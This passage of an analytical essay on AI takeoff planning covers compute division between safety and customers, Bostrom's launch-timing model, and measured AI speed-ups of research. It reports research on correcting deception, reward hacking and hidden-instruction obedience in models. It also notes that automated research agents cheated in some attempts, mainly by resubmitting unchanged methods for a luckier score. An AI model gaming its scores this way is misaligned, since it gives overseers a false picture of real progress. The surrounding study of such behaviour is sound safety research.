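Gan traces the result to three modelling choices, one of which is that services count equally at every date, apart from the small discount. Customers therefore lose more from giving up a given share of services late, when the laboratory has more compute and better models. In economic models where people value extra consumption less as they get richer, growth instead shifts resources towards safety.

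The model also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because a very capable AI still under control can help align its successors. If danger continues, safety knowledge gained late protects against more of the remaining danger. The ratio of safety to customer compute then falls more slowly, but with a constant yield it still falls.

The standard model's most relevant assumption for a productive crunch period is that safety learning depends on the share of compute used, not the amount. Using 5 percent of a laboratory's compute therefore produces as much learning in month 18 as in month 1, even though that share is eight times as much compute by then. If the part of learning that needs compute instead grows with the square root of the amount, compute growth raises the value of safety and customer compute equally. It then no longer affects the comparison between them, and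 the 5.5 percent threshold disappears. A planner who expects late research to benefit from running many more AI researchers should prefer this square-root version.

Transfer loss also favours later research. The 3.16-fold threshold then applies to the rise in yield multiplied by the gain in retention. If yield triples, and early research keeps half its value while later research keeps all of it, the product is 6, which exceeds the threshold. On the rough calculation above, however, even a factor of 6 would not make the ratio rise.

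The same assumptions can thus favour both a pause at month 9.2 and a safety share that shrinks relative to the customers' share from the start. These results are compatible because Gan ranks pauses by danger alone, while the division of compute also depends on what customers lose, and they lose more from a given safety share every month.

Not knowing the yield makes little difference to the choice of a constant share. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work, with yields from a quarter to one and a half times the standard value. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also advance capability, a single rule chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant rule for each version. The probability of catastrophe still varied widely. When customers could use all the freed compute, it was 31 percent under this rule with the highest yield and 97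 percent with the lowest. In the other three versions, where safety research also sped up capability research, the rule fell short of the best constant rule by up to 5.9 percentage points under the standard limit.

### Bostrom's phases

In Gan's scenarios, the yield of safety research rises smoothly with capability, if it rises at all. In Bostrom's multiphase model, it jumps when researchers can study the real system instead of its precursors (the "safety windfall"), and progress then slows again. The planner in this model chooses how long to pause before deploying the system and, in one version, how quickly to reach it.

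The planner counts only people now alive, an objective Bostrom calls person-affecting. These people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence, and might have 1,400 with it if all goes well. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but about one in forty of them dies that year, before the benefits arrive.

A simpler version with one steady rate of safety progress shows how this works. Let P be the current risk of catastrophe at launch and g the rate at which research lowers it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. To maximize expected years of life, the planner should keep waiting as long as

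g · P > m₀ · (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the catastrophe risk that another year of research removes. The right side is roughly the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀)

This formula reproduces the waiting times that Bostrom gives for the simple model.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
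|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Faster research leads the planner to wait for a lower risk, but the risk falls so quickly that the wait is often shorter. When research is very slow, the planner waits only if the risk starts above 69 percent, because a year's delay would otherwise reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile.

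The same condition explains why Bostrom's planner hurries first and pauses later. At a risk of 5 percent, another year of research is worthwhile only if research lowers the risk by at least 37 percent a year. Research on precursors may lower it more slowly than that, in which case the planner hurries through that stage. Research on the real system may at first lower it much faster, in which case the planner pauses to do more research and launches once progress slows again. The full model also includes a discount rate of 3 percent, a better quality of life after launch and diminishing value for extra years of life, so its thresholds differ.

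For a wide range of starting risks and rates of progress, Bostrom finds that the best pause after the system becomes available lasts from months to a few years. If the planner can also speed up development, in many scenarios it is best to launch earlier than the default date. In several others, the planner speeds up the first phase but still launches later than the default date, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

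Another version adds safety tests. The developer runs one each time research has lowered the risk by a further 20 percent, and a system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. Under the best policy, the developer usually launches within a year or two if the system turns out to be fairly safe, and waits longer if it keeps failing. A developer with a fixed launch date can't use the test results, so Bostrom recommends deciding in advance how to respond to them.

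### Whether the hurry depends on the objective

Bostrom also planned to analyse the impersonal view, on which future generations count and existential risk is the main concern, but set that analysis aside for length and says it "might never get done". Judging by the simple model, adopting this view would change the advice a great deal. If the planner cares only about humanity's survival, the background risk of extinction from other causes, here an illustrative 0.1 percent a year, replaces m₀, and m₁ drops out. If the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and research lowers it by 10 percent a year, the best wait then rises from 9.4 years to about 38.

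The case for rushing the first phase also weakens. At a 5 percent risk, this planner would want another year of research on precursors even if it lowered the risk by only 2 percent. On either view, a burst of fast progress once the system exists is a good reason to pause at that point. It is a reason to get there sooner only if waiting does harm, as it does for Bostrom's planner because people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. This agrees with Byrnes's argument that bringing the crunch period forward merely throws away the years before it.

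Pauses can also go wrong in ways that neither model captures. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Work may move to less careful developers. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends.

In Gan's model, this last effect can help, because a laboratory that resumes with more compute spends less time at each dangerous level. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The benefit depends on the assumption that the danger of advancing doesn't vary with speed. If rapid progress is more dangerous per step, as Bostrom fears, the benefit could disappear, or the pause could make catastrophe more likely.

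### Research before the takeoff period

Gan's models are about how to schedule compute and pauses within the takeoff period, and Bostrom's is about when to launch the system. None of them includes a researcher or donor deciding today whether to wait. Gan sets safety knowledge to zero at the start of the takeoff period, so earlier work has no effect. In Bostrom's model, research before the system exists proceeds at a fixed rate, and nobody chooses how much effort to put into it.

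Gan's equations can still show how much more productive research during the takeoff period would have to be to match research done before it. Knowledge that exists when the period begins protects against all of its danger, while knowledge gained partway through protects only against the danger that remains. For a small amount of research, the break-even multiplier is therefore the total danger divided by the remaining danger. The table gives this multiplier for the full-speed path, counting any gain in retention as part of it.

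| Month of the takeoff period | Danger still ahead | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 9 | 94% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 17 | 48% | 2.1 |
| 17.5 | 31% | 3.3 |

For most of the crunch period, a modest productivity gain is enough to make research done then worth more than the same effort spent beforehand. The required multiplier rises steeply in the last month. These figures leave out diminishing returns, which increase the multiplier needed by anyone who wants to save a large share of their effort for the crunch period.

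To use the table, a planner has to know how much protection today's research provides on the same scale. In the standard scenario, earlier work equivalent to one month of takeoff research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. Nobody knows how many years of present effort that would take. Gan estimated the yield by judging what a year of safety research would achieve once AI can already automate software engineering, and the yield may rise a great deal before then. Gan mentions an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but adds that nobody has measured its productivity in terms of danger removed.

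## Measured and forecast speed-ups of safety research

Safety knowledge has no agreed unit, so researchers have measured things that are easier to count. Some studies count activity, such as lines of code written or experiments run, and others count output, such as programs released or faults in a model fixed. Activity can grow without much more output if people use the extra code for work that wasn't worth doing before. Output can grow without much more knowledge if the extra results are wrong or don't apply to the systems that are eventually built. A planner who estimates k directly from the amount of code written will probably set it too high.

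Much of the evidence comes from AI research in general, where companies keep detailed records and benchmarks give quick answers.

### The pace of AI research at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR published the closest outside look so far at how much AI speeds up an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary of the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

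METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

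METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. If that means 80 percent of the increase over the old pace, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a modeller would need in order to work out how the speed-up might carry over to safety research.

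Earlier estimates were lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that six weeks before METR's assessment an Anthropic document had put it at 1.5 or more. Forecasts of k from early 2026 may therefore also be too low, at least for tasks with clear answers.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

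Researchers supply only part of what drives AI progress, so they must work much more than twice as fast to double its pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster they would need to work.

Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose compute used to contribute c to yearly growth and algorithms contributed s. If compute still contributes c, algorithms must contribute c + 2s to double total growth, which is 2 + c/s times their old contribution. This multiple is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

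She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important in finding better algorithms, so progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times as fast takes a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be about 10. Anthropic's staff have informally put it at about 12. Cotra compares such a speed-up to living through ten days for every day that passes outside, so it needs no reduction for crowding.

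Estimates differ on how large a speed-up in labour the same doubling of progress requires. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eightfold. Anthropic had claimed that doubling progress would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing, which the post interprets as about fortyfold and considers far too high. People who accept METR's estimate could therefore still disagree by a factor of eight about how much faster researchers now work.

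The same speed-up in labour could raise the output of safety research more than that of capability research, because much safety research needs less compute. Suppose output is proportional to labour^(1−a) · compute^a, where a is smaller for research that depends less on compute. If labour becomes ten times as fast and compute stays the same, output rises 3.2-fold when a is one half and 7.9-fold when a is one tenth. This comparison assumes that AI speeds up safety researchers' tasks as much as it speeds up well-specified work on capabilities.

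All these speed-ups compare researchers who use AI with researchers who don't, whereas k compares researchers in the crunch period with today's researchers. If AI already makes people ten times as fast and will make them 50 times as fast in the crunch period, k is 5. k therefore depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up research. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 when it was written. If today's speed-up is 1.6, a 50-fold speed-up in the crunch period would give a k of about 31.

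### How much of the work AI leads

A company can also measure how much of its research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish this share, along with how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their compute. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that Anthropic put its own figure at 26 percent.

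*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and did none of the work entirely on its own.

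Claude can lead a task without speeding it up. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while nothing else changed, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A fivefold speed-up would require the other 74 percent to become 3.7 times as fast too. Most of any large gain must therefore come from tasks that people and Claude do together, and we can learn little about those from the 26 percent. The model also graded its own contribution.

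Asking staff how much faster they work also has problems. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic published in February, thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time tasks take, and value, meaning what respondents, their team or their leadership would find worthwhile. Speed can increase more than value because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly. For example, a researcher might ask for ten extra charts that would each once have taken a day, and truthfully report saving ten days despite learning little from them.

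### When activity outruns output

Experiments avoid some of these problems, but they are getting harder to run. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI tools made software developers take 19 percent longer on their tasks, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. METR (2026) later thought developers had probably become faster with newer tools, and its raw data also suggested this. But METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could no longer reliably measure time for people running several AI agents at once. It described these data as very weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

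The largest study of activity and output, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), covers ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows activity and output after developers adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as multiples of what they would have been without the tools.

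| What the study counted | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity rose by up to 180 percent when measured in commits. Releases, the closest thing to finished software, rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether users take time to find them.

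Human work after the coding stage explains the pattern best. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two begin with equal weight, even unlimited AI output can raise the result of a stage by only 26 percent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the same bottleneck at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

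A very large rise in code can also mean that much of it has little value. According to a comment on an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, if researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion, even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. Any larger increase means that the other work has also become faster, or that people are writing code they would once have considered not worth writing.

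AI could speed up safety research more or less than it speeds up ordinary software development. Safety results don't need customers, so market demand doesn't limit them. But a false claim that a system is safe can do harm long before anyone notices, so checking may be a larger share of the work than it is for an app.

### Agents that do safety research

The most direct evidence on safety research comes from an experiment with AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked the agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in data. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier work, proposed training methods, tried each method for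 about half an hour on a single chip, and posted the results for the others to read.

Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on just one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

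The agents improved the score on all ten failures. Models trained with their top methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities had scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

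Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, and selecting the highest of many noisy scores overstates performance. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

The agents still cost much less than the human researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents running for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one idea from a human researcher.

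However, a funder can already get that saving today, so k for this kind of work depends only on how much better or cheaper the agents will become. An experiment in which present agents do well can therefore lower the estimate of k, even though it looks like evidence that a crunch period would be productive.

Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But when the agents working on sycophancy lost their survey of earlier research, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. This second comparison had only one run per condition, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that existing research can make AI labour more productive even where a researcher's advice at the time adds nothing. The multiplicative model assumes that early work has this effect on later labour.

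Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten failures together. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65 percent on a test of behaviour covering the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The agent used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than published training methods use. This result is encouraging for a plan in which each model helps align a more capable successor, but it covers only failures that people already know how to look for.

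The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Other safety work would give such agents fewer chances to learn. A failure that appears only after an AI agent has worked for days takes much longer to test for than the half-hour training runs here. If each trial took two days, an agent could make one attempt in the time it now makes 96. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that progress may become slower on alignment than on capabilities as the remaining failures get harder to observe.

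### Work without a score

The agents in that experiment needed people to choose the failures and the benchmarks. METR has since tested AI on work closer to making those choices. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added more open-ended tasks to the tests behind its time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task required models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Together with the benchmark experiment, these results fit Africa's forecast that AI would speed up well-specified technical work far more than formalising.

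The January 2026 forecast that capability research would reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research gives a similar reason for the difference. Its author spent about a week on it and predicted the order but no dates. The speed-up is relative to research with the tools of January 2026, so it needs correcting only for progress since then, not for the help researchers already had.

Scores for safety and capabilities research overlap considerably, despite their different averages. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities scored 5.9 out of 10 for how easily AI could speed them up, research on controlling untrusted AI scored 5.8, and interpretability, the study of how models work inside, scored 5.5. All three scored higher than algorithms for pre-training, at 5.4, where the need for compute limits the speed-up. Alignment theory came last at 4.0, and the software that lets models act as agents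 came first at 7.4. The author was unsure of the ratings and did not account for how well each kind of work can run in parallel or where human bottlenecks lie, but expected much the same order for any speed-up from twofold to thirtyfold.

Differences in feedback account for nearly all of the gap between the two groups. If feedback were as good in the safety areas as in the capability areas, and nothing else changed, the safety average would rise to 6.4, close to the 6.5 for capabilities. Chen and colleagues worked in an area of safety research that already has such feedback. Building good benchmarks for other failures could therefore raise the late multiplier a lot, though METR's test suggests that people still have to design the benchmarks.

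### What companies could record

The public record lacks the measurements a planner most needs. Chan and colleagues noted in March 2026 that there was little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, or on how often human reviewers miss AI errors. They recommend that companies track progress in automating safety research separately from progress in automating capability research.

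Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would be the most useful for estimating k, especially if companies also ran them in safety teams, but they take much more effort than surveys or tests of AI systems. Records of how researchers spend their time would show how many hours go to checking, and re-examining past decisions would show which errors reviewers had missed. Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure is enough. For example, they would see a serious problem if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while more of its work proved defective, and neither measure alone would reveal this.

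Knowing how a company divides its compute between safety and capabilities would help too, but outsiders have had trouble confirming this. METR planned to check it at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic did publish its own figures for one week in July. According to IT之家, the company cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training leading models, so safety's share of compute doesn't show how much effort goes into it.

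### From a measurement to k

A planner can turn such records into a late multiplier by counting the human hours behind one finished piece of research, today and in the crunch period. Suppose today's project takes hᵢ hours on task i and v₀ hours of checking AI work. If task i becomes gᵢ times as fast as it is today, and checking takes v₁ hours by then, the speed of late research relative to research now is

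s = (Σ hᵢ + v₀) / (Σ hᵢ/gᵢ + v₁)

Using today's hours as the baseline accounts for the help that AI assistants already give. Adding up hours instead of averaging speed-ups weights each task correctly, because the tasks that AI has made fast no longer take up much of the total.

The table applies this to an invented project that would take 100 hours without AI. In this example, AI makes coding and experiments four times as fast today. In the crunch period, it makes them 40 times as fast and doubles the speed of choosing the question and interpreting the results.

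| Task | Without AI (hours) | Today (hours) | Crunch period (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | 60 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Choosing and sharpening the question | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Interpreting the results | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Checking AI work | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 26.5 |

Today's project is 1.7 times as fast as one without AI, close to the 1.6 estimated for research engineering earlier in the year. The late project is about 2.3 times as fast as today's (60/26.5) and 3.8 times as fast as one without AI. The speed-up for coding alone would be 40.

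If today's results stayed fully relevant, k would be 2.3. The threshold for holding back half of the effort was 5, assuming a returns exponent of 0.3 and five ordinary years followed by a six-month crunch period that is certain to be usable. Under the same assumptions, the best share to hold back at a k of 2.3 is about a quarter. For k to reach 5, the late project would have to be 14.5 hours shorter, at 12 hours. Making the experiments instant would save only 1.5 of those 14.5 hours. If experiments and checking took as long as in the table, people would have to choose the question and interpret the results in 5.5 hours, about seven times as fast as today.

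Checking could easily take longer than the table allows. If late AI systems produce arguments that are hard to follow and reviewers need 15 hours instead of 5, the project takes 36.5 hours and s falls to 1.6. Cutting the checks would make research look faster, but more of the results might be wrong.

A funder should compare costs in dollars rather than hours. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour for people and $4 an hour for an agent. At those rates, if the project uses 100 agent-hours today and 200 in the crunch period, its cost falls from $9,400 to about $4,800, so a dollar spent in the crunch period buys about twice as much research. Most of the cost in both periods is human work, so as long as the project needs that much of it, cheaper agents hardly change the result.

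The share of today's results that will still apply to the final systems, ρ, can change k much more. Since k = s/ρ, a speed-up of 2.3 gives a k of about 4.5 if half of the results will still apply, and 5 if 45 percent will. If there is only an 80 percent chance that the crunch period is usable, the share must fall to 36 percent before holding back half is best. The speed-up experiments don't measure this share. Estimating it would require testing how well safety methods developed for older models work on new ones.
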